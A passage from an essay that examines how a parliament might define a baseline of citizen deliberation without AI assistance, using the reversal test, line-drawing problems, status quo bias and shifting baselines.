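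| Rule | Translation tool | Search engine with AI summaries | Book drafted with AI | Human expert who consulted an AI | Skilled human campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: no AI | Out | Out | Out if the rule covers indirect use | Out if the rule covers indirect use | In |
| Function: no recommendations | In | In, unless the summary gives a verdict | Out if it argues for a verdict | In for facts, out for advice | Out |
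| Quality: nothing people cannot check | In if a bilingual person can check it | In if it links to its sources | In | In if she explains what the AI contributed | In if opponents can reply |
| Aim: nothing optimised to persuade | In | In, apart from advertising | Depends on how the author chose the wording | In, unless she is campaigning | Out |
| Independence: nothing everyone relies on | In if few members use it | Out if everyone uses the same one | In if few members read it | Out if every expert asked the same AI | In if there are several, on different sides |
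| Date: nothing from 2022 or later | Older versions in | Out | Out | Out | In |

The source rule clearly excludes the translation tool and admits the campaigner. If the parliament is worried about steering, the rule should do the opposite. The tool mostly passes on what other people said, while the campaigner's job is to change minds, and the debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were good at this. Excluding the tool could also exclude members who need it, which would make the panel less representative of the public.

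Translation is not always harmless, however. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count live translation and captioning among the uses of AI that help people engage with one another. But they object to tools that soften harsh language. If a member says that deleting AI systems is murder and her neighbour reads that she has "serious concerns", the tool has changed the deliberation without recommending anything.

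The case of an expert who consulted an AI is hard because "consulted" can mean many things. She might have asked it to check her arithmetic, find studies she had missed, or tell her what to advise. Under the function rule, only the last use counts against her, although a list of studies can also slant her testimony. The organisers would learn more by asking what she used the AI for and whether she would have said anything different without it than by asking whether she used one, though she may not know if her testimony would have been different.

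How the organisers treat the AI-drafted book shows whether they care about an argument's origin or its merits. Readers can look up its references and reject its reasoning, as with any other book, and if they do, it is hard to say how the AI drafting harmed them. The drafting does matter if the same model drafted hundreds of such books, because a member who reads five of them may think she has found five authors who agree.

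### Matching rules to jobs

For the second panel to serve as a comparator, the organisers should remove only the influence the parliament wants to measure. This is usually a reason to choose the source rule and state its scope clearly. The rule can admit campaigners, provided both panels hear the same ones.

The function rule can define another comparator. In the earlier invented figures, support for protecting AI systems was 54% on the panel with web search and 60% on the panel that also had an AI adviser. Suppose a third panel has an AI system that supplies information but makes no recommendations, and its support is 58%. Then 4 of the 6 points added by the adviser came with the information, and its recommendations added the other 2. Organisers can use the aim rule in a similar way by comparing a system instructed to persuade with the same system without that instruction, as Luettgau and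 colleagues did.

A standard needs to exclude help in a way that gives people more reason to trust the conclusion. The source and date rules do not do this, because human help and old help can both be bad. The quality and aim rules come closer, since they exclude help that people could not test and help that someone chose for its effect. But the evidence from Landes and colleagues suggests that being able to check is not enough. A verdict deserves more weight if members did check, for instance by finding errors planted in a briefing. The independence rule helps when a parliament treats a large majority as evidence that the majority is right, because 80 votes that all come from one source are little more evidence than that source alone.

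Another kind of authority has little to do with being right. People often think they should accept a law because citizens like themselves made it, even if someone wiser would have made a better one. The argument that citizens owe one another reasons is strongest here. But it requires only that humans make the decision and answer for it, and they can do both after taking advice from an AI system, as they can after reading a book. A modest version of Rivelli's rule would protect this kind of authority, since it leaves the final reasons to people who can defend them.

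If the panel is a fallback for the adviser, the organisers should exclude any assistance that might fail at the same time. The independence rule comes closest to doing this, and the source rule is only a rough substitute. If the translation app and the search summaries run on the same company's model as the adviser, one fault could disable all three. A panel that relied on the app would then need human interpreters ready. If the app runs on a separate system, members can keep it.

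A fallback also depends on what people practise beforehand. Chwalisz and colleagues compare the abilities needed for deliberation to muscles that weaken without use, and sort uses of AI by whether they strengthen an ability or replace it. Turning a dense briefing into a podcast may help members reason about the evidence, whereas presenting them with finished conclusions does the reasoning for them. A tool that asks a member which of her values conflict gives her practice in examining her views, but one that drafts her speech takes away practice in giving reasons.

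The paper takes this distinction from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, and says the effects on people's abilities still need to be measured. It also stresses that the same tool can help in one setting and harm in another. A summary of yesterday's discussion may help members who correct it together, but members who simply accept it lose a chance to work out what they think. To maintain a fallback, the organisers may therefore need different rules on different days. Members could use AI in ordinary sessions for anything that leaves the reasoning to them, and on some days do without anything that depends on the adviser.

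## Whether the line is arbitrary or favours the status quo

Suppose the organisers replace their fine distinctions with a simple rule. Until the vote, members of the second panel may use only the kinds of help that citizens had in 2020, plus evidence about the AI systems they are discussing. The panel votes against legal protection, and a campaigner for protection complains to the parliament. She says that 2020 is an arbitrary year. She also says the organisers picked it because it resembles the world they are used to, and that they have presented their own habits as human judgment.

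Either complaint could be right without the other. If the organisers had picked the year at random, the choice would be arbitrary, but nobody's habits would have influenced it.

### Two ways for a line to be arbitrary

People call a line arbitrary either because they see no good reason to have one or because they see no reason to put it exactly there. The voting age is arbitrary only in the second sense. In most countries citizens can vote at 18, and nobody can say what a person gains on her eighteenth birthday that she lacked the day before. But a toddler can't weigh up a manifesto and most adults can, so it makes sense for people to get the vote somewhere in between. Governments could test each person instead, but when several American states had literacy tests for voters, officials used them to keep Black citizens from voting. An age limit is cruder but much harder to abuse. It also does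 limited harm to people just below it, since nearly all of them will soon be old enough.

The organisers can defend having a line in a similar way, since the parliament can learn what its AI adviser adds only by comparing the panel that used it with people who did not. There is no reason to prefer 2020 to 2019 or 2021, but the organisers don't need one as long as all three years would have led to much the same verdict. The campaigner would have a fair complaint if she could show that an equally sensible year would have reversed the verdict.

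Whoever draws the line does need to say what it is for. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women lined up by height and someone who must mark where they become tall. That person can't place the mark sensibly without knowing its purpose, because reaching a high shelf takes less height than playing professional basketball. Kolber thinks American juries face the same problem when they decide whether a driver who killed someone was reckless enough for murder or only for manslaughter. Courts give them a vague phrase about extreme indifference to human life and usually don't tell them what sentence each verdict carries.

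### From one grain to a heap

An ancient puzzle seems to show that no line could be right. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains are not a heap, nor are three, and by the same reasoning nor are a million. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. Here is a version about the panel:

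1. If an AI system wrote nothing that the members read, they reached their verdict without AI.
2. If a verdict counts as reached without AI, it would still count if an AI system had written one more sentence of what the members read.
3. So a verdict counts as reached without AI even if an AI system wrote every sentence that the members read.

The same argument works in reverse. If an AI system wrote everything, the members had its help. If taking away one sentence never changes that, they had its help even if it wrote nothing. The two conclusions contradict each other, so something must be wrong with the idea that one sentence never matters.

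Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Some think there is an exact sentence at which the verdict stops counting as reached without AI, although nobody can know which. Others think "without AI" has many acceptable precise meanings, each with its cut-off at a different sentence, so the second premise is false whichever meaning we choose. On another view, truth comes in degrees. Suppose the members read 1,000 sentences, and each AI-written one makes "they reached the verdict without AI" 0.001 less true. Each step makes almost no difference, but all 1,000 together take the claim from completely true to completely false.

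On each of these views, the two ends of the series differ. *Drawing the Line*, from a LibreTexts online textbook, describes the line-drawing fallacy of inferring that two things do not differ because there is no definite line between them. A sceptic about unassisted judgment would commit this fallacy by concluding that, because everyone has had some help, a citizen with a library card and a citizen with a persuasive chatbot are in the same position.

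### When an inexact line is good enough

Even if the two ends of a spectrum differ, a line in slightly the wrong place can do a lot of damage. Friedman points out in *Mapping Problems* that courts turn certainty of guilt, which comes in degrees, into a yes or a no. If someone sues for £100,000, she gets everything if the court thinks she is 51% likely to be in the right, and nothing if it thinks 49%. Kolber calls this kind of legal relationship "bumpy". In a "smooth" one, a small change in the evidence would lead to a small change in the payment, so a small error would do only a little harm.

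A small change in where the line is drawn can matter much more when the baseline is a standard than when it is a comparator. If the organisers ban AI for four weeks before the vote when five would have been better, the adviser's measured influence will probably change only slightly, and they can report the ban's length. But suppose that 49% of members support protection after a four-week ban and 51% after a five-week ban. If the parliament has promised to follow the verdict reached without AI, the choice between four weeks and five decides whether owners may delete AI systems without good cause.

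The legal philosopher Larry Alexander raised a related puzzle in "Scalar Properties, Binary Judgments". We usually judge an act to be either permissible or forbidden, yet the judgment often depends on something that comes in degrees, such as the size of a risk. Alexander wondered how a slight increase could make a permissible act forbidden, and why we don't simply judge acts as better or worse.

A parliament can defend the sharp lines in its own rules on practical grounds, because it must either pass a bill or not and people can follow a simple rule more easily. Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, describes a trade-off between reflecting moral differences accurately and keeping the law simple and clear. He thinks we often lack the evidence to tell which matters more in a given place and time, so he rejects the general claim that law should usually be as gradual as morality.

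This practical answer works for a ban on phones, but not for the claim that a verdict has authority only if its makers had less than a certain amount of help. The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks any threshold on a scale of better and worse will be arbitrary. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that Norcross can't justify saying this is always so. Lawlor seems right, since a threshold may mark a place where something else changes. For example, panel members may at some point depend so heavily on an adviser that they can no longer defend their votes themselves. That point is blurred, but there is an obvious reason to care about it.

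The parliament might prefer to drop the threshold and give a verdict more weight the less help its makers had, so that a panel 60% of the way to being unassisted would get 60% of the authority. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021), by Leo Katz and Alvaro Sandroni, warns against treating in-between cases this way, because doing so assumes that we can rank them. Suppose one member spends ten hours using a chatbot to translate testimony, while another spends a minute asking it how to vote. The first had more help measured in hours, but the second probably had more measured by effect on the vote. We have no single scale of assistance for deciding which of them was closer to judging alone. Katz and Sandroni note that the law draws lines even where there is no natural place for them, and the difficulty of ranking cases helps to explain why.

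When reasons leave a range of acceptable places to draw a line, it helps to choose the one that other people would also choose. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Many picked Grand Central Station at noon. The station was no better a meeting place than hundreds of others, except that each person expected the other to think of it. Such places are now called focal points.

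Schelling thought that limits in war work in the same way. In the Second World War, both sides largely kept to "no gas" on the battlefield. Other limits were possible, such as using gas only in defence or only against soldiers, but the two sides could hardly have settled on the same one without detailed negotiations. "No AI" appeals to a panel for the same reason. Its members can guess roughly what the rule means and notice an obvious breach, whereas they would immediately argue over "no AI that does more than 30% of the reasoning". The appeal weakens as AI becomes part of ordinary software, because people will no longer mean the same thing by "no AI".

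Familiar arrangements make good focal points because people know them. The organisers could therefore choose the conditions of 2020 simply because everybody remembers roughly what they were, without thinking them better than other conditions.

### Therapy and enhancement

Medical ethicists have argued for decades about the line between therapy and enhancement, which also depends on what is normal. Therapy restores normal health or functioning, and enhancement goes beyond it. The philosopher Norman Daniels discussed two boys who will both be about 160 cm tall as adults. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, and the other has short parents. Growth hormone injections might make either boy taller. They would count as therapy for the first and enhancement for the second, even though both boys would be equally short without them and might mind it just as much.

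Daniels defended the distinction as a rough guide to what a health service owes people. It can do that job reasonably well even if the boy with short parents would gain from being taller. Similarly, the organisers might treat an AI adviser as an enhancement and a translation app as a kind of therapy, because the app lets a member follow the evidence as well as her neighbours do. This would be a sensible way to decide who gets an exception to the ban, but it would not show that help above the normal level makes judgments worse. In 1820 many people could not read, so by the standards of that year a written briefing pack would have been an enhancement for them.

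### Existing arrangements as neutral ground

In 1905, in *Lochner v. New York*, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 1987 article, "Lochner's Legacy", that the Court had chosen the wrong baseline. On his account, the judges treated the common law rules of property and contract as part of nature, although earlier judges had developed them. So they saw the existing distribution of wealth as neutral, and a law that changed it as interference on behalf of one side. But an employer's bargaining power also came from law, including the property rules that made him the owner of the bakery.

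Sunstein (1993), in *The Partial Constitution*, extended the criticism to the constitutional law of his own time, which he thought still treated the status quo as neutral and any departure from it as partisan. David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* disputes the historical claims that the judges saw the common law as natural and that the Court later gave up *Lochner* because it realised that government inaction was the wrong baseline. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that his article "was not a work of legal history" and called Bernstein's a valuable but incomplete addition. People can make the mistake Sunstein described even if those judges did not.

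The organisers would favour the status quo if they assumed that the AI adviser interferes with the panel and that everything already in the room is neutral. The panel was also influenced by the people who chose the witnesses and wrote the briefing pack, and by search rankings and personalised feeds. Anyone who treats the views people would have held without an AI system as their natural views is treating the effects of these influences as natural too. So the campaigner can fairly object if the parliament's report says that the adviser "distorted" the verdict by six points, when the comparison shows only that the verdict changed.

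Under Sunstein's argument, people who defend an existing arrangement have to give reasons, as people who propose a new one do. The argument doesn't show that existing arrangements are bad, or that a new one would be better.

### If more help is bad, would less be good?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, count a preference for the status quo as status quo bias only if it is inappropriate. As evidence of the bias, they cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with the reliable supply and 58% of those with the unreliable supply preferred the combination they already had, while fewer than 6% of either group preferred the other group's. Some customers may have arranged their lives around the supply they were used to, and Bostrom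 and Ord accept that any one study of this kind has other possible explanations. But they think the research as a whole suggests that the bias is widespread.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias in moral arguments. Their example is a safe, affordable way of making people more intelligent. Many people believe that the overall consequences would be bad, and most of them would also believe that making people *less* intelligent would be bad. If both beliefs are true, average human intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Most points on a typical curve are not local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if we were at one. People who hold both beliefs therefore have to explain why we are, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

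The organisers' position might go like this:

1. More assistance than citizens had in 2020 would make their deliberation worse overall.
2. Less assistance than they had in 2020 would also make it worse overall.
3. So the amount of assistance in 2020 was at a local optimum.
4. Few amounts are local optima, so anyone who accepts 1 and 2 should explain why this one was.

Many people already use chatbots in 2026, so the conditions of 2020 are no longer strictly the status quo. The challenge still applies, because the claim that past conditions were best needs as much explanation as the claim that present conditions are.

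Some people can escape the argument by rejecting the second premise. Bostrom and Ord read the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, as thinking that parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, and they say his view may therefore pass the test. Someone who believes that personalised feeds had damaged public debate by 2020 could say that citizens would deliberate better with the help they had in 2000, but then she should want the panel to work under the conditions of 2000. By contrast, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried in a report that much longer lives might lose some of their worth, said that it would not favour shortening lives either, and did not pursue the matter. An organiser who distrusts chatbots but would never give up web search also needs to explain why both more and less help would be worse.

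The third premise depends on putting all assistance on one scale, and the examples of the member with the translator and the member who asked how to vote already make that look doubtful. The organisers could instead measure something specific, such as the hours a citizen spends with AI advisers. Almost everyone was at zero hours in 2020, and nobody can go below zero. The best amount of a harmful thing is often zero, as it is for lead in drinking water, so if AI advice is harmful, it would be no surprise if the 2020 amount were also the best one.

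Critics of AI advisers can therefore pass the test by giving AI a scale of its own, but they need a reason for doing so. If advisers offer the kind of help that people already got from books, experts and search engines, they belong on the wider scale and critics still have to answer the challenge. If advisers bring a new danger, such as steering millions of people individually, a separate scale makes sense.

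Bostrom and Ord say that the test's verdict is less definite for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. The test is therefore stronger against someone who objects to ten minutes a week with a chatbot than against someone who objects to having one present throughout the deliberation. The test also concerns only consequences, so a citizen who thinks people have a duty to work out their own laws could object to advisers even if the advisers improved every decision.

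### The double reversal test

In Bostrom and Ord's second version, a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will end up more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put new poison in the water to prevent this. People who took the therapy and then recovered from the poison are as intelligent as they would be if they had taken it in a world without the poison, so Bostrom and Ord argue that taking it in that world would also be good.

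The treatment is therapy while the poison lasts and enhancement afterwards, although the treatment itself hasn't changed. The example contrasts two meanings of "status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Someone who defends the present level when it is about to fall but accepts a higher level when it is about to rise can't be using either meaning consistently.

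For assistance, the argument could run as follows:

1. Junk text floods the web, and citizens find less reliable information than they did in 2020. It would be good to give panels an AI adviser that makes up for exactly what they have lost.
2. Years later, search companies clear out the junk. It would be bad to withdraw the adviser merely to stop citizens having more help than in 2020.
3. So it would have been good to give panels the adviser even if the junk had never appeared.

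Someone who fears steering can reject the first premise. The adviser restores the *amount* of help citizens had, but the help now comes from a single source that talks to each of them individually. She might want the parliament to hire librarians instead.

The second premise is also weaker than its counterpart. Keeping people's intelligence at its old level would mean damaging their brains, whereas the parliament can switch off the adviser, as a patient puts away her crutches when her leg has healed. Bostrom and Ord allow for such cases. If a natural change threatened to make everyone shorter, they say, we might give people growth hormone to prevent it and stop when the threat passed, because being taller than now has no obvious benefit. The two sides disagree about whether advisers are more like intelligence or more like height.

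Even someone who accepts both premises may resist the conclusion, because people learn things between the two decisions. After years of use, the parliament would know how often its adviser had been wrong and whether anyone had tampered with it. A good record would be a good reason to keep the adviser, but the parliament has no record when it first decides. Bostrom and Ord consider a similar difference, that people might have got used to the therapy in the meantime, and think it too small to matter. A safety record matters much more. We can remove its effect by supposing that the parliament learned nothing in those years, but then the second premise is much less obvious.

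The test does apply to one common attitude. Some people would accept an adviser as a repair but reject the same adviser, with the same record, as an improvement. If the only difference they can point to is how much help citizens used to have, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

### Reasons to stay close to what people had

The organisers might say that older forms of help have a known track record. People have had centuries to learn how books mislead and a few decades to learn how search engines do, and institutions have adapted. Bostrom and Ord discuss a biological version of this reply, in which evolution has already brought a trait to its best value. They accept it for the ratio of heart size to body size. But the argument works only if the trait does the same job now as when it evolved, its costs and benefits have not changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and what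 helped our ancestors reproduce also makes life go well.

The conditions of 2020 do badly by these standards. Whether software deserves legal protection is a new kind of question, and detailed explanations of anything have become much easier to get. Personalised feeds were too recent for institutions to have adapted to them. Some sources of information also survive because they sell advertising, so their survival is poor evidence that they help people judge well. A track record justifies trusting familiar help more than unfamiliar help, but it builds up gradually and so doesn't justify choosing one particular year. It also gives the organisers a reason to relax the rule as evidence about AI advisers comes in.

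Changing anything also has transition costs. Bostrom and Ord's example is the metric system, which few people doubt is better than American units, although the cost of switching might still outweigh the benefit. Introducing advisers would mean training staff and rewriting procedures. People easily exaggerate these costs, because they come once while the benefits continue. They also count against abandoning whatever arrangement is in place, so they are a reason for caution about change but not for preferring the conditions of 2020. Citizens who now ask a chatbot about everything would face transition costs if they returned to those conditions.

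Irreversible risk is a more serious consideration. Suppose, using invented figures, that advisers have a 99% chance of improving a country's decisions by 10 units and a 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of 2,000 units, perhaps because someone uses them to steer a whole population. The expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1, so the parliament should refuse them. If the possible loss were only 500 units, the expected value would be +4.9 and the parliament should accept them.

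Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't favour the status quo. Bostrom and Ord add that people find it easier to picture the dangers of something new than its benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people, unable to foresee literature or music. Advisers might likewise help people notice a moral error as bad as Aristotle's view of slavery. A parliament can't calculate such dangers and benefits precisely, but it can introduce advisers slowly, keep the power to switch them off, and delay permanent decisions. The reasons for this caution would also have applied to the web in 1995, so they don't establish that 2020 was the right place to stop.

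The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different defence of existing things, arguing that people have reason to keep something valuable even if they could replace it with something somewhat more valuable. One of his examples was his own Oxford college, All Souls. In "Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value", Jacob Nebel draws on this idea to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational.

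Cohen's view seems the best answer to the reversal test. Someone who shares it can think that both more and less assistance would be worse without claiming that the present amount just happens to be the best, because they value that amount partly because people already have it. A parliament might value the practice of citizens persuading one another without a machine for the same reason, and decide to preserve it.

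Cohen's argument supports keeping the practice more than trusting its verdicts, though. A woman may treasure her grandfather's watch, and refuse to exchange it for a better one, without setting her clocks by it. The argument's conclusion also depends on when it is applied, because it supports keeping whatever valuable things exist at the time. It might have favoured panels without AI for someone deciding in 2020, but by 2050 citizens may have a long, cherished tradition of deliberating with AI advisers.

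### A base year need not be a good year

The organisers can use 2020 only as a comparator without claiming that it was a good year for deliberation. Statisticians set a price index at 100 in some base year without believing that prices were fair that year. Climate scientists report global warming relative to the average temperature between 1850 and 1900, largely because that is the earliest period with thermometer readings from enough of the world.

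Unlike the others, this reply explains why someone would choose a date around 2020. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so 2020 falls shortly before most citizens could consult anything like an AI adviser. The parliament wants to know what changed when they could, so a year just before then is a sensible place to start measuring. The year 2021 would serve equally well, and choosing between the two is as harmless as choosing a base year.

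Some results do not depend on the baseline. In the earlier invented example with two advisers, the gap between them is 13 points whichever baseline the parliament uses, because it subtracts the same number from both. If the parliament only has to choose the adviser that moves people less towards protection, it doesn't need to debate which baseline is right.

### Shifting baselines

A baseline that always follows the present can hide large losses over time, a problem the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly called the shifting baseline syndrome in 1995. He noticed that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. The stocks had shrunk further by the time the next generation arrived, and those scientists took the smaller stocks as normal. Each generation therefore measured only a modest decline, and hardly anyone noticed the total loss.

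He wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously as evidence. In one, a colleague's grandfather fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden, and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept catching in his nets. A scientist who had never seen a tuna there would not have thought to count them as missing.

The same thing could happen to a fallback. Suppose that each generation of citizens is a tenth worse than the last at following a long argument without an adviser, and compares itself only with that generation. After four generations, citizens would have about 66% (0.9⁴) of the original ability, but each generation would have reported only a small loss. A parliament that updated its idea of "normal help" every few years, as the reversal test might seem to encourage, could miss this decline completely.

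Forgetting is not always a loss, however. Most people today take adult literacy for granted, and nobody considers it a syndrome that they don't miss illiteracy. With fish, the earlier condition was fairly clearly better because there were more of them. With assistance, people still have to judge whether the earlier condition was better. Fixing a date doesn't settle that question, but it preserves the information they would need to answer it.

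Shifting baselines are also a problem for the organisers, because their 2020 baseline may itself have shifted. Someone who remembers politics before social media might think much had already been lost by then. An earlier baseline would show how much changed between one kind of help and another, but it would not show unassisted judgment, since earlier citizens depended on newspapers, clergy and teachers.

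Very old baselines also become hard to use because the questions change. A panel from 2015 didn't consider whether owners may delete AI systems, and by 2050 that question may mean something different. Price statisticians face a similar problem when goods disappear from the shops. They price the old and new baskets of goods for the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. The parliament could likewise run panels under both its old and new rules in any year when it changes what a panel without advisers may use. Small errors at each join would add up, so comparisons across several changes would be only approximate.
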